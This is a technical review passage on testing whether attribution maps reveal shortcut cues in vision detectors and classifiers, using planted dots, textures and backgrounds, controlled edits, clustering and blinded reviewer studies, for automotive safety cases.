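Suppose every pedestrian in a training set has a blue dot beside one shoulder. If a detector trained on these images does worse on pedestrians without the dot than a detector trained on clean images, it has learned to use the dot. A faithful map should then highlight the dot for at least some detections. But the detector has also learned something about heads and legs, and nobody knows exactly how much it relies on each, so the test can show whether a map highlights the dot but not whether it gives the dot the right share of the attribution.

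The drop in performance is essential to the test because a network may ignore a cue in its training data. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) added a patch to some of the dog photographs used to train image classifiers. As the share of dogs with the patch grew, the classifiers made more mistakes on ships with the patch and on dogs without it. A map can highlight the patch in a photograph of a ship, but no map can highlight the patch missing from a photograph of a dog or the pavement missing from the motorway.

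*How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) gets a more complete answer by placing circles, squares and triangles on crowded scenes from the *Where's Waldo?* books. The scenes have no connection with the shape's class, so only the shape can predict it, and any attribution on the background is an error. This is a good test of whether a method can locate a small object, but a method could pass it by always favouring objects. A test for shortcuts has to plant the cue outside the object.

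### Coloured dots on fire hydrants and stop signs

Petsiuk and colleagues planted two cues to test D-RISE. In every COCO training image with a fire hydrant, they put a blue dot on the top left corner of the hydrant's box. They marked stop signs with a yellow dot on the top right corner. They then trained YOLOv3 on these images for 50 epochs (passes through the training data).

On clean test images, AP fell by 10.96% for hydrants and 12.69% for stop signs, while the other classes were unaffected. These are relative drops, so an AP of 0.80 for hydrants would become 0.71. The detector had evidently learned to use the dots, but it could still find most of the objects without them.

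Petsiuk and colleagues then moved the dots in test images. When they put the blue dot well away from a hydrant, the detector reported a second hydrant in the background and labelled the real one a bottle. The map for the false hydrant highlighted the dot. According to the text, the map for the "bottle" highlighted the top of the hydrant, which looks like a bottle top. But the figure's caption attributes both errors to the dot, so the cause of the bottle label is uncertain. When they moved the dot inside the hydrant's box, the detector drew a narrower box, which suggests it had also learned to use the dot to locate the box's edge.

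An image with a yellow dot gave a similar result. The detector correctly found a red stop sign but also reported a blue sign below it as a stop sign. Petsiuk and colleagues found that the map for the false detection highlighted the dot, but the map for the correct one did not. A detector can therefore use a shortcut for one detection and not for another in the same image, so an engineer who looked only at the map for the real stop sign would have missed the shortcut.

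The average maps for both classes had a bright spot in the corner where the dots had been during training. Petsiuk and colleagues argue that engineers could take such a spot as a warning before any errors occur. But they call their analysis retrospective, and they knew the colour and position of each dot before looking. They present selected examples and average maps, but do not count how often the maps highlighted the dot or compare D-RISE with other methods on this task.

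A coloured dot is also easier to find than most real shortcuts. It is small, bright and always in the same corner, while a kerb is long, dull and close to the feet, where some attribution is expected anyway. The experiment is good evidence that D-RISE can reveal a compact cue at the edge of a box, but much weaker evidence that it can reveal reliance on a kerb.

### Textures behind handwritten digits

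*Grid Saliency for Context Explanations of Semantic Segmentation* (Hoyer, Munoz and colleagues, 2019) measured how well several methods found a cue planted entirely in the background. The networks did semantic segmentation, which gives every pixel a class label instead of drawing boxes. Each image showed a handwritten digit, with one texture behind its upper half and another behind its lower half.

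In the biased training sets, one digit always appeared with a particular texture in one of the two halves. That texture never appeared with any other digit in the strong version, but sometimes did in the weak version. The networks then segmented the biased digit worse on images with random textures, which confirmed that they had learned the cue. They also got worse at some other digits, such as fours when the texture went with nines, so it is worth checking every class after planting a cue.

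Grid saliency, the method Hoyer and colleagues were testing, keeps the object visible and replaces everything else with a plain colour. It then searches for the smallest part of the context that restores the original prediction. The search minimises this quantity:

loss(M) = λ × (area of M) + average of max( f_original − f_M , 0 )

M is the part of the context that stays visible, f is the network's score for the object's class, and the average covers the object's pixels. A larger λ gives a smaller map. If the object is enough on its own, the best M is empty.

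Hoyer and colleagues measured what share of each map's context attribution lay in the half with the planted texture. Grid saliency scored above 0.9, while plain gradients, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients scored about 0.5, as a random map would. Integrated gradients reacted to biased digits but also gave high values for unbiased ones. Hoyer and colleagues concluded that gradient methods are poorly suited to finding context bias.

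That conclusion seems too broad. The gradient maps used absolute values, so they couldn't separate support for a class from evidence against it. The version of integrated gradients tested also left out the usual multiplication by the pixel values. The planted texture filled half the background, so a search over a 4 × 4 grid could find it much more easily than a thin kerb. The experiment didn't include ODAM or LRP. The experiment does show that a map can put a lot of attribution on the context and still miss the part that matters.

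Hoyer and colleagues also applied grid saliency to real photographs. A network had labelled a cow on a road as a horse, and the map highlighted part of the surroundings. When they removed the context, the network labelled the cow correctly. On Cityscapes, bicycles received 22% of the context attribution for correctly labelled riders, but only 10% for riders mislabelled as pedestrians. These results fit the idea that the network recognises riders partly by their bicycles. However, the mislabelled riders may have had less visible bicycles, so we can't tell from the percentages alone what caused the errors.

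### Comparing context scores with altered backgrounds

A planted cue has one known location. Dreyer and colleagues planted nothing in the training data and instead tested whether context scores predict how a network reacts when the whole background changes. They used two segmentation networks and two detectors, YOLOv5 and YOLOv6.

L-CRP, an extension of layer-wise relevance propagation, makes a separate map for each channel in a chosen layer by propagating only that channel's relevance back to the pixels. If a channel responds to wheels, its map shows which wheels contributed to the detection.

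The test compares each channel's context score, the share of its positive attribution outside the object, with its background sensitivity, which measures how much its relevance changes when the background does:

S = Σⱼ wⱼ × |Rⱼ − R′ⱼ| / max( |Rⱼ| , |R′ⱼ| )

Rⱼ is the channel's relevance for detection j in the original image, and R′ⱼ is its relevance after the change. The weights wⱼ add up to 1 and are proportional to the size of Rⱼ. Suppose a channel's relevance falls from 0.8 to 0.2 for one pedestrian and stays at 0.2 for another. The relative changes are 0.75 and 0, the weights are 0.8 and 0.2, and S is 0.6.

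Dreyer and colleagues changed the backgrounds of 60 random detections in eight ways. They used grey noise, coloured noise, plain grey and a random colour, each at full strength and blended equally with the original. If the context scores are right, channels with high scores should also have high sensitivity. The table gives the correlation between score and sensitivity across all four networks, and the typical gap between them (the root mean square deviation) for the two detectors. "Relevance propagation" uses the relevance map at the chosen layer without tracing it down to the pixels.

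| Source of the context score | Correlation | Gap, YOLOv5 | Gap, YOLOv6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-CRP | 69.4% | 15.7 | 16.7 |
| Relevance propagation | 66.8% | 21.9 | 16.9 |
| Activations | 65.1% | 37.7 | 41.4 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 43.0% | 25.5 | 25.7 |
| Spatial Sensitive Grad-CAM | 40.1% | 28.9 | 23.9 |
| Grad-CAM | 24.7% | 25.9 | 23.1 |

Activations do surprisingly well on correlation, given that they aren't specific to any detection. Correlation ignores a constant error, so context scores of 70, 80 and 90% would correlate perfectly with sensitivities of 20, 30 and 40%, even though every score is 50 points too high. Dreyer and colleagues found that activations overestimate context, which explains their large gaps.

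The main weakness of the test is that the sensitivity is computed from relevance scores, so L-CRP and relevance propagation are partly compared with themselves, while the Grad-CAM methods are compared with a different kind of calculation. The context scores also use channels and detections selected with L-CRP. These advantages could explain some of the lead over Grad-CAM, although activations come close without them.

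A second problem is that relevance starts from the detection's class score. If a grey background halves that score, the relevance of a channel that responds only to the person may halve too. The channel would then seem sensitive to the background, even though its response to the person hasn't changed. Comparing context scores with changes in the detector's output would avoid the circularity, and Dreyer and colleagues did this for a few cases.

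### The dog and the frisbee

L-CRP had shown that some of YOLOv6's frisbee detections relied on channels that respond to dogs. Dreyer and colleagues then painted out the dog in the earlier frisbee example, and the detector missed the frisbee.

They then left the images unedited and switched off the dog channels inside the network. In images with both a dog and a frisbee, this lowered the frisbee's class score, before conversion to a probability, by about 6%. In images without a dog, it made no significant difference. This control shows that switching off the channels doesn't simply damage all frisbee detections.

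The 6% drop is a much smaller effect than the lost detection suggests. If the score were 2.0 before conversion to a probability, a 6% drop would lower the probability only from 0.88 to 0.87. The painted image may have been unusually sensitive, other channels may also carry information about the dog, or the painting may have disturbed the area around the frisbee. One lost detection justifies a larger test, but does not show that YOLOv6 generally needs dogs to find frisbees.

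Surfboards gave a similar result. Switching off channels that respond to people lowered surfboard scores more than switching off surfboard channels lowered person scores. In some images, switching off three of a layer's 512 channels made the detector miss the surfboard.

Dreyer and colleagues explain this by how often the objects appear together in the training data. A person is present in 97% of the images with surfboards, but a surfboard is present in only 5% of the images with people. The detector rarely had to find a surfboard without a person nearby. This is only one pair of classes, but it suggests that engineers can look for possible shortcuts before producing any maps by counting how often objects appear together. If 97% of the pedestrians in a training set stand near a kerb, the kerb is a cue worth testing, even if many kerbs have no pedestrians nearby.

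### Hiding parts of a pedestrian

Attribution maps and image edits can lead to very different conclusions, as a 2026 study of drone footage shows. In *Semantically Grounded Explainability for Pedestrian Detection Using Anatomical Proportions and Grid-Based Visualization*, Galdi and Giot used Cascade Mask R-CNN, a multi-stage detector trained on CrowdHuman. They made maps with Ablation-CAM, which resembles Grad-CAM but weights each channel by how much the score drops when that channel is switched off.

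The maps were brightest on the legs when averaged over many pedestrians. Galdi and Giot then hid different parts of each person by filling them with the average local colour.

| Hidden part | AP | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 86.51 | 57.38 |
| Head (top eighth) | 81.98 | 55.09 |
| Legs (bottom quarter) | 79.83 | 54.53 |
| Lower half | 68.37 | 49.74 |
| Upper half | 35.25 | 30.22 |

Hiding the upper half lowered AP by 51 points, while hiding the lower half, which includes the legs, lowered it by 18. An engineer relying on the map would have expected the opposite. Even hiding the head, which has half the area of the leg region, lowered AP more relative to its size than hiding the legs did.

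AP here is higher than recall, which shouldn't happen if AP is the area under the usual precision-recall curve and both cover the same detections. Galdi and Giot must have calculated one of them differently, so the AP figures should be read with some caution. Ranking by recall gives the same order, so the main finding doesn't depend on the exact AP figures.

Part of the drop may also come from how predicted boxes are matched to the full box. If only a person's lower half is visible and the detector draws a tight box around it, that box has an IoU of just 0.5 with the full box and may count as a miss. The same applies when the lower half is hidden, so matching doesn't easily explain the difference between hiding the upper half and hiding the lower half. An edit test should still record the box as well as the score, because a change in the box alone may turn a detection into a miss.

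When Galdi and Giot hid the lower half of the body, the maps became brighter on the upper half. The detector can apparently use either half to some extent, and a map of the whole person doesn't show what the detector would use if one half were missing. They cropped the maps to the pedestrians' boxes and never changed the surroundings, so the study doesn't show whether Ablation-CAM finds context shortcuts.

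### A procedure for confirming a suspected cue

Suppose several maps suggest that a pedestrian detector relies on kerbs. The following procedure tests this on the detector itself.

1. Write down the suspected cue and the expected effect before editing anything. For example, replacing the kerb near a person's feet with plain road should lower the detection's score by at least 0.05 more than a control edit does.
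2. Choose new images from many different scenes. The images that raised the suspicion are likely to exaggerate the effect, because the engineer noticed them for their bright kerbs.
3. Edit only the kerb. Keep the person's pixels and shadow unchanged, and compare the two files to make sure that the editing tool hasn't altered anything else.
4. Make a control edit in a second copy of each image. It should have the same size and shape, be equally far from the person, and use the same tool, but replace something the maps rank low, such as a patch of plain road.
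5. Run the detector on all three versions with the same settings. Record the score of the best-matching candidate, its IoU with the original box, and whether the pedestrian is missed at the threshold the car will use.
6. Compare the two edits image by image.

The measurements should cover the edited pedestrian separately from the rest of the image. When Zlotnikov and colleagues rotated a single object in each photograph, Faster R-CNN's misses rose by 147% for the rotated objects but by 15% for all the objects in the images. The second figure shows the effect on the whole scene, but it would hide a serious problem with one pedestrian.

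Keeping candidates with very low scores also helps. Zlotnikov and colleagues count a candidate as present if its IoU with the true box is at least 0.5 and its score is at least 0.01. If removing the kerb leaves such a candidate with a lower score, a lower threshold could recover the pedestrian but would produce more false alarms. If the candidate disappears, changing the threshold won't help. In their tests, lowering the threshold recovered only part of the lost recall.

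Suppose the engineer tests 200 pedestrians, and their average score falls from 0.80 to 0.62 without the kerb and to 0.77 after the control edit. The kerb's own effect is then 0.15. If the differences between the two edits have a standard deviation of 0.20, the standard error is 0.20 / √200 = 0.014, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.12 to 0.18. Suppose also that 30 pedestrians are missed only without the kerb, and 6 only after the control edit. If both edits were equally likely to cause a miss, a split at least this uneven would occur less than once in 10,000 tests. These calculations treat the pedestrians as independent, so 200 frames from one video wouldn't be enough.

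*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) points out that most work using attribution to study shortcuts examines images one at a time, without statistical tests over a dataset. It uses permutation tests to compare models, and the same method works for edited images. The engineer randomly swaps the labels "kerb" and "control" within each pair, recalculates the average difference, and repeats this thousands of times. If the real difference is larger than nearly all the shuffled ones, chance is an unlikely explanation.

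The reverse edit is also worth trying. If a detector relies on kerbs, adding one beside a person on an open road should raise the person's detection score. Adding one where nobody is standing may even produce a false pedestrian detection, as the blue dot produced a false hydrant detection.

### When the edit itself causes the change

As in deletion tests, a detector may react to the marks left by an edit instead of to the missing kerb. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) found that blanking out a small part of an image, no matter which part, could make convolutional classifiers choose the wrong class, apparently because they responded to the pattern of blanks. The control edit guards against this, provided it leaves equally visible marks.

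Removing all the surroundings is riskier than removing one cue. *Object-Only Is Not Context-Free* (2026) studied networks that search for images of the same object. When a search failed after the background was blanked out, the object's features had become most similar to those of images with plain backgrounds. The network had mixed the blank area into its description of the object. The networks relied on context much more for small objects, so distant pedestrians need particular care.

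The choice of fill can reverse the result. For YOLO26M, Zlotnikov and colleagues found that plain-coloured backgrounds reduced misses by 2.7%, while smooth, low-frequency noise increased them by 10.8%. New natural backgrounds increased them by 23.5%, counting one object per image. An engineer who tried only plain colours might have concluded that this detector doesn't rely on context.

Replacing a kerb with something realistic is usually better than covering it with a blank patch, but the inpainting model that generates the replacement adds its own assumptions. *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description* (2026), a study of models that describe images, dealt with this by removing the same objects again with a second, very different inpainting model. Zlotnikov and colleagues varied how they blended objects into new backgrounds, from a raw cut and paste to heavy smoothing, which changed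 the size of the effect but not the overall pattern.

As another control, the engineer can remove the kerb and have the same tool paint a new one in its place. If the score falls as much as it did when plain road replaced the kerb, the editing probably caused the drop. The engineer can also compare pedestrians with and without kerbs in unedited images, matched for size, lighting and how much of the body is visible. The two groups may still differ in other ways, but this comparison has different weaknesses from an edit, so agreement between the two methods is stronger evidence than either alone.

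### Cues that can replace one another

An edit can also miss a real dependence. Suppose a detector uses either the kerb or a row of parked cars as a sign that a pedestrian is likely, and gives the following scores:

| Kerb | Parked cars | Score |
|---|---|---|
| present | present | 0.80 |
| removed | present | 0.79 |
| present | removed | 0.78 |
| removed | removed | 0.45 |

Removing both cues lowers the score by 0.35, but removing them one at a time lowers it by only 0.01 and 0.02, which would suggest that neither matters much. The detector would perform badly on a motorway, where both cues are usually absent.

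An engineer can look for this by replacing all the suspected cues at once. If the score hardly changes, the detector probably doesn't need them for pedestrians who are as visible as those in the test. If the score falls but no single edit explains the drop, the engineer can test the cues in pairs. Five suspected cues require one edit that replaces all of them, five single edits and ten paired edits. With a control for each, there are 32 edited versions of an image, far fewer than D-RISE needs for its maps.

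## Looking for shortcuts that nobody suspected

An engineer can test a cue by editing it out of an image, but only if somebody already suspects it. Some cues are hard to guess. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* mentions models that were supposed to predict the quality of sheet metal products from the forces applied, but relied on production speed instead. A street detector might depend on a smear on one camera's lens. A reviewer who looks through enough attribution maps might notice such a cue without knowing about it beforehand. Two studies of image classifiers tested whether people could do this, and the results were mostly discouraging.

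### Dogs on planted backgrounds

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) planted a cue that filled the whole background by putting every bird in a training set against a sky and every dog in a bamboo forest. The resulting classifier was right on 97% of images that showed only sky or bamboo. They then compared maps from 15 attribution methods with an ideal map that had all its attribution on the background. Most of the maps did show the problem, with a structural similarity (SSIM) to the ideal map between 0.44 and 0.70 for 13 of the methods and below 0.1 for the other two.

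The study then tested whether people would act on such maps. Fifty-four volunteers, most of whom had some experience with machine learning, played quality testers at a company that sells dog-breed classifiers. They saw photographs with the model's predictions and maps, and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether the model was ready to sell. The faulty model had learned from photographs in which each breed had its own background, such as a canyon for beagles. The table gives the average ratings.

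| Maps shown | Sound model | Faulty model |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | 3.88 | 2.35 |
| SmoothGrad | 3.77 | 1.98 |
| Integrated gradients | 2.81 | 3.05 |

Adebayo and colleagues stress that the volunteers were unsure about the faulty model and that some would still have sold it. But with two of the three attribution methods, the volunteers rated it at least 1.5 points lower than the sound model, which is a large drop. With integrated gradients, they rated it slightly higher. No group judged the models without maps, so the edited photographs may account for some of the drop.

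The volunteers firmly rejected two other models, one trained on random labels and one with a scrambled last layer, mainly because they could see the predictions were wrong. A detector that relies on a shortcut usually draws correct boxes on familiar streets, so reviewers can't count on wrong predictions to spot the problem there.

### Reviewers who did not know the cue

*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested more directly whether explanations help people who don't know what to look for. The researchers planted three cues, one at a time: a hospital tag, vertical stripes and a blurred background. The classifiers estimated bone age from hand X-rays, graded knee arthritis or recognised dog breeds. The researchers counted a model as faulty only if adding the cue to images from other classes switched its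 prediction to the cue's class more than 85% of the time.

For hand X-rays with the tag, the faulty model's maps had an SSIM of 0.65 to 0.81 with an ideal map that marked only the tag. For the blurred background, the range was 0.13 to 0.21. The four gradient methods could therefore locate the visible tag but largely missed the blur.

Maps from the sound model also resembled the ideal map for the tag, with an SSIM of 0.46 to 0.61, even though this model ignored the tag, so a reviewer could easily report a fault that doesn't exist. On a street, bright lane markings might cause the same mistake.

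The study also compared the two models' maps of X-rays without a tag, since a reviewer who doesn't know the cue may see only such images. SSIM was 0.35 to 0.39 for three of the methods and 0.75 for guided backpropagation. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that such a reviewer would get no warning from the maps. That seems too strong for the first three methods, because the researchers' own rule of thumb treats an SSIM of 0.2 to 0.4 as only weak similarity. But two sound models trained from different random starts might differ just as much, so the scores for these three methods are hard to interpret either way.

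For the user study, 200 people rated models on the same five-point scale. About half had trained a machine learning model before. Only one of the two groups knew that the model might rely on a spurious cue. Participants saw SmoothGrad maps, a ranking of the training images that most influenced a prediction, or results from TCAV, which measures how sensitive a class score is to a concept that the user names. A control group saw only the predictions. The table gives the median ratings.

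| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Without a warning, people who saw SmoothGrad maps gave the faulty model a median rating of 3, while the control group gave it a 4. The maps raised some doubt, but not enough for people to reject the model, and warning them didn't change the median. The rating fell to 2 only when people had both TCAV and a warning. TCAV needs somebody to name the cue, so it can't find one that nobody has thought of. The ratings don't show how many people could have said what was wrong with the model, which is what an engineer needs to know.

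### What carries over to detectors

Neither study used a detector, D-RISE or ODAM, so the figures don't transfer directly. Reviewers of a detector have one advantage because they know where the object is. A high context score can direct them to an image even if they don't know which shortcut to look for, and it would probably have flagged the planted skies and bamboo. It would help less with a cue inside the object's bounding box.

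The other difficulties apply to detectors too. A reviewer can overlook a correct map, or see a bright region and report a cue that the detector doesn't use. If no image in the batch contains the smear on the lens, no map can highlight it.

User studies in papers on detectors gave people easier tasks than finding an unsuspected shortcut. Petsiuk and colleagues showed people D-RISE maps from a stronger and a weaker detector. People preferred the stronger detector's maps 50.2% of the time and the weaker one's 27.4% of the time, and had no preference the remaining 22.4% of the time. This measures how plausible the maps looked, as does the survey in which people most often ranked ODAM's maps first. Neither study asked people to find a fault. Zhao and Chan's crowd test had a right answer, but it tested only whether people could tell whose detection a map explained.

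### Information that people may not see

The maps may contain more information than reviewers notice. In response to the second study, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replaced the human reviewer with a trained classifier in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*. For each planted cue, they trained 100 models that relied on it and 100 that didn't. They trained the classifier to distinguish the two kinds using maps from 140 of these models, then tested it on maps from the other 60.

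The models sorted simple computer-generated shapes, and the maps came from integrated gradients. On flat shapes, the classifier classified a model correctly from a single map 72 to 83% of the time, depending on the cue, compared with 50% for guessing. On three-dimensional shapes, it was right at least 98% of the time. On flat shapes from the cue's class but without the cue, it was right 84 to 90% of the time. One possible reason is that a network that relies on a stripe in a fixed place may react to that place even when the stripe is missing.

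Cardozo and colleagues also criticised the use of SSIM in the earlier study. In a test with artificial maps, pure noise scored 0.965 on the measure for known cues, almost as high as perfect maps, which scored 1.000.

The reply shows that maps can contain evidence of a shortcut even when people are likely to miss it. It doesn't show how to find an unknown shortcut, because the classifier learned from 70 models that relied on the same cue it was tested on. A team would need to know the cue already to prepare such examples. Cardozo and colleagues suggest that people often couldn't see the difference, but they didn't test this on anyone.

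Researchers have used explanations to uncover real shortcuts, such as a classifier's use of background snow to recognise wolves. Adebayo and colleagues argue that many of these successes involved cues that someone already suspected. In one well-known exception, researchers found an unsuspected cue by comparing thousands of attribution maps instead of studying them one by one.

### Grouping maps from a whole dataset

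Spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) sorts maps into groups, so that a person can look at a few examples from each. In 2019, its inventors used it to discover that a classifier trained on PASCAL VOC recognised horses partly by a copyright tag in the corner of the photographs. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, explain the steps. SpRAy first makes a map for every image, usually at reduced size, and calculates how similar each pair of maps hᵢ and hⱼ is:

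sᵢⱼ = exp( −‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖² / 2σ² )

Identical maps get a 1 and very different ones get nearly 0. The width σ sets how quickly the similarity falls. SpRAy usually keeps only the links between each map and its nearest neighbours, which gives a network of maps described by a matrix S. It then computes

L = I − D⁻¹S

where I is the identity matrix and D is a diagonal matrix with each map's total similarity to the others. The eigenvectors of L with the smallest eigenvalues give every map a short list of coordinates. If the maps form two groups with no links between them, all the maps in a group get the same coordinates, so a standard clustering program can separate the groups easily.

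Suppose 200 out of 10,000 pedestrian maps have a bright spot in the corner of the frame. A reviewer who looks at 50 random maps would see one of them on average and might dismiss it as noise. If SpRAy puts the 200 in their own group, the pattern is much harder to miss.

The attribution maps need some preparation before clustering, because pedestrians appear in different places and at different sizes. Cropping and resizing the maps around each detection box would line up kerbs under people's feet, but a logo in the corner of the frame would end up in a different position in each map. Clustering the full-frame maps would keep the logo in one place but not the kerbs, so it makes sense to do both.

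Petsiuk and colleagues found no anomaly in COCO like the horse tag. This is only weak evidence that COCO has none, since their average maps would blur such a tag.

Delzer and Bender tested how well SpRAy detects shortcuts when few training images break the link between class and cue. They trained classifiers on nine versions of five datasets. In most versions, only 8 of the 800 training images had the rarest combination of class and cue. Ordinary testing did little to reveal the shortcuts. One classifier, trained to recognise cancer in tissue samples, relied on the colour cast of each hospital's images. It scored 99% on validation images with the same bias but only 55% on a balanced test set.

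In four of the nine versions, SpRAy failed to sort the images by cue well enough to be useful. In some of the others it succeeded only after a lot of tuning, and Delzer and Bender doubt that someone who didn't know the cue would have found the same groups. So an engineer who runs SpRAy and sees nothing odd can't conclude that the detector doesn't rely on shortcuts.

### Testing a list of candidates

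Other methods search a whole dataset but require the user to name a suspected cue first. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) describes OSCAR, which divides each image into regions, ranks them by average attribution and takes each region's median rank over the test set. It does this for three models: the one under test, a baseline trained on balanced data and a model trained to predict the suspected attribute, such as a person's sex. If the tested model ranks regions much as the attribute model does, it may be using the same features.

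The two rankings could also agree because both models look at faces. OSCAR therefore uses partial correlation, among other measures, to remove what they share with the baseline. In its usual form, with T for the tested model, A for the attribute model and B for the baseline, this is:

r(T, A | B) = ( r_TA − r_TB r_AB ) / √( (1 − r_TB²)(1 − r_AB²) )

If r_TA is 0.60, r_TB is 0.70 and r_AB is 0.50, the result is 0.25 / 0.62 = 0.40. A permutation test then checks the result against chance.

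Achara and colleagues report that the correlations rise and fall with the strength of the planted association in photographs of faces, chest X-rays and brain scans. In all three, the same region of the image tends to show the same part of the body. Street scenes aren't aligned this way, so a version for detectors would need regions defined relative to the bounding box, such as the ground below it. It would also need two more trained detectors and a label for the suspected attribute in every image.

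*Hide and Seek* (Tokas, Nair and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a network relies on named concepts, without needing labels or access to its weights. A model that matches images with text finds the 50 images closest to a phrase such as "photo of a person smiling" and locates the matching patches. The method then hides those patches and measures how much the tested network's output changes. These tests showed that several image-captioning models favoured male wording when a picture contained a tie or a toaster.

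An engineer could test a long list of street objects with a method like this and find a cue that nobody had seriously suspected, as long as it was on the list. But a long list produces false alarms. With 103 concepts, the number in one experiment by Tokas and colleagues, about five would pass a 5% significance test by chance even if none mattered. Any concept that stands out therefore needs to be tested with a controlled edit on new images.

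### When the cue is missing from the image

No map of the driver on the motorway can highlight the missing pavement. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* deals with this by making maps of the training images instead. It first looks for training images that influenced the result, by comparing the direction in which each one would change the network's weights with the direction for the test image:

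influence = cos( ∇L_train , ∇L_test )

Here ∇L is the gradient of the training loss with respect to the weights. The method then takes the gradient of this influence with respect to the pixels of the training image, which gives a map of the parts of that image that affected the new prediction. The paper reports that such maps exposed planted patches that ordinary maps had missed.

For the missed driver, the map might highlight pavements in training images of city pedestrians. The experiments covered only classifiers. A detector would need a loss for a single object, which is harder to define when no box matches that object. But the idea suits the errors that matter most here, where the detector fails because something is absent.

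### Cues on the object itself

Even a perfectly faithful map shows only where the evidence is. If the torso is bright on the map, the detector may be using the torso's shape or the orange of a work jacket, and the map looks the same in both cases. The table gives examples of cues that a location map can't separate from the object, along with edits that could separate them.

| Possible cue | What the map highlights | Edit to try |
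|---|---|---|
| Colour of work jackets | The torso | Recolour the jacket |
| Texture of clothing | The clothed parts of the body | Change the texture but keep the outline |
| Motion blur on people walking | The person, especially the edges | Sharpen the person, or blur someone standing still |
| Size in the frame | The person | Enlarge or shrink the person, with the feet still on the ground |

In one of the datasets that Delzer and Bender used, the task is to tell growing ovarian follicles from immature ones by their layers of cells, but size is a natural shortcut because 80% of the growing follicles are large and 83% of the immature ones are small. A map that highlights the follicle can't show whether the classifier counts layers or measures size.

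Two methods can help when nobody has named a cue to test. SpRAy can cluster attributions from a deeper layer, where colour and shape may activate different channels even though they occupy the same pixels. A counterfactual explanation changes an image as little as possible, while keeping it realistic, until the model changes its answer. Delzer and Bender show one for a classifier that was supposed to recognise smiles, in which a program made a watermark bolder instead of changing the person's mouth. For a pedestrian detector, a similar program might turn a grey coat orange.

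### A blinded review

An engineering team can plant shortcuts to measure whether its reviewers would find one they didn't know about. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) proposes a shared collection of deliberately faulty models and datasets with decoy cues for this purpose. A team could make a smaller version for its own detector.

1. Train several copies of the detector with different planted cues, such as a mark near the box, a blurred background and a colour on the object. Train some clean copies too. Check that each faulty copy really relies on its cue.
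2. Collect images from many places and cameras, with the planted cue in some of them. Include missed objects, false detections and low-confidence detections as well as confident, correct ones. A shortcut often shows itself in errors, as when a planted dot made YOLOv3 report a fire hydrant that wasn't there.
3. Give each reviewer a batch of images and maps from one model. Hide the model's name, the number of faulty models and the kinds of cue. Use the same colour scale for all the maps.
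4. Ask reviewers to name the cue they suspect and point to it. A rating of how much they trust the model isn't enough.
5. Give other reviewers the same images and detections without maps.
6. Mix in batches from the detector that will go into the car, and test any cue that reviewers report there with a controlled edit.
7. Report the hit rate for each kind of cue, along with the share of clean models in which reviewers claimed to find one.

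The batches have to be large enough to contain the cue. If a cue appears in 1% of detections, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one example. A single example is easy to overlook, but a sample of 1,000 would contain about ten.

Suppose reviewers with maps name the right cue in 12 of 20 faulty models, a hit rate of 60% with a 95% confidence interval of 36 to 81%. If reviewers without maps find 9 of the 20, the difference could easily be due to chance, so the team has little evidence that the maps helped. If reviewers with maps also report a cue in 5 of 20 clean models, some of the cues they report in the real detector will probably be false alarms too.

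The overall rate can hide large differences between cues. If the 12 hits include all ten models with a bright mark but only two of the ten with a blurred background, the team should report 100% and 20% separately. Quoting only the overall 60% in a safety case would overstate the chance of finding a cue like the smear on the lens.

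## Deciding what a map can support in a safety case

A blinded review measures how often a team's reviewers find a hidden cue with the help of maps. The team then has to decide how much weight the maps deserve in the safety case, which depends on how it uses them. Maps can suggest hazards to test, help explain a failure, or support a claim that the detector doesn't rely on shortcuts. Maps that are good enough for finding hazards may be worthless as support for that claim.

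### Three uses and what each requires

Maps need the least validation when they are used only to find hazards. If a map highlights a kerb and an engineer then tests the detector on pedestrians without kerbs, the test shows whether the detector relies on the kerb, and the safety case can cite the test and leave the map out. A false alarm wastes a few dozen edited images. If the maps miss a cue, the team is no worse off than before, as long as nobody takes the lack of a warning as reassurance. The engineer can pick striking examples and doesn't need to know how often the maps miss a cue. The method should still pass the weight test.

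Explaining a failure, such as a car not braking for a pedestrian, takes more care because the map has to describe that one event. Investigators need the exact weights, the image as it reached the network, and the full list of candidate boxes, including the weak ones. They also need a method that explains one chosen detection, which rules out EigenCAM. It is safer to write down several possible causes and test each one by editing the recorded frame, because investigators who already know the outcome can easily accept the first plausible bright patch as the cause. If adding a pavement restores the detection, the missing pavement probably contributed to the miss in that frame. Only tests on other images can show whether the fault is general.

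The claim that a detector doesn't rely on shortcuts is the hardest to support, because the evidence for it is the absence of attribution on them. A map that shows no attribution on the kerb supports the claim only if it would have shown some had the detector relied on the kerb. The team therefore needs to know how often its maps reveal a shortcut when the detector does rely on one. It also needs a random sample of detections and a limit, set in advance, on how much attribution may fall outside the object.

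### What safety guidance asks for

ISO 21448 is a road vehicle standard on hazards that arise when a system works as designed but isn't good enough, such as when a detector with no faulty parts misses people in unusual places. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) summarises the process from a draft of the standard. Developers look for conditions that could trigger a hazard and test the scenarios they know to be dangerous. They then search for unknown dangerous scenarios and add any they find to the known list. Attribution maps can help with this search by suggesting conditions to test. If a map highlights the kerb when the detector finds a pedestrian, it suggests "pedestrian with no kerb" as a triggering condition, and a scenario test then shows how serious it is.

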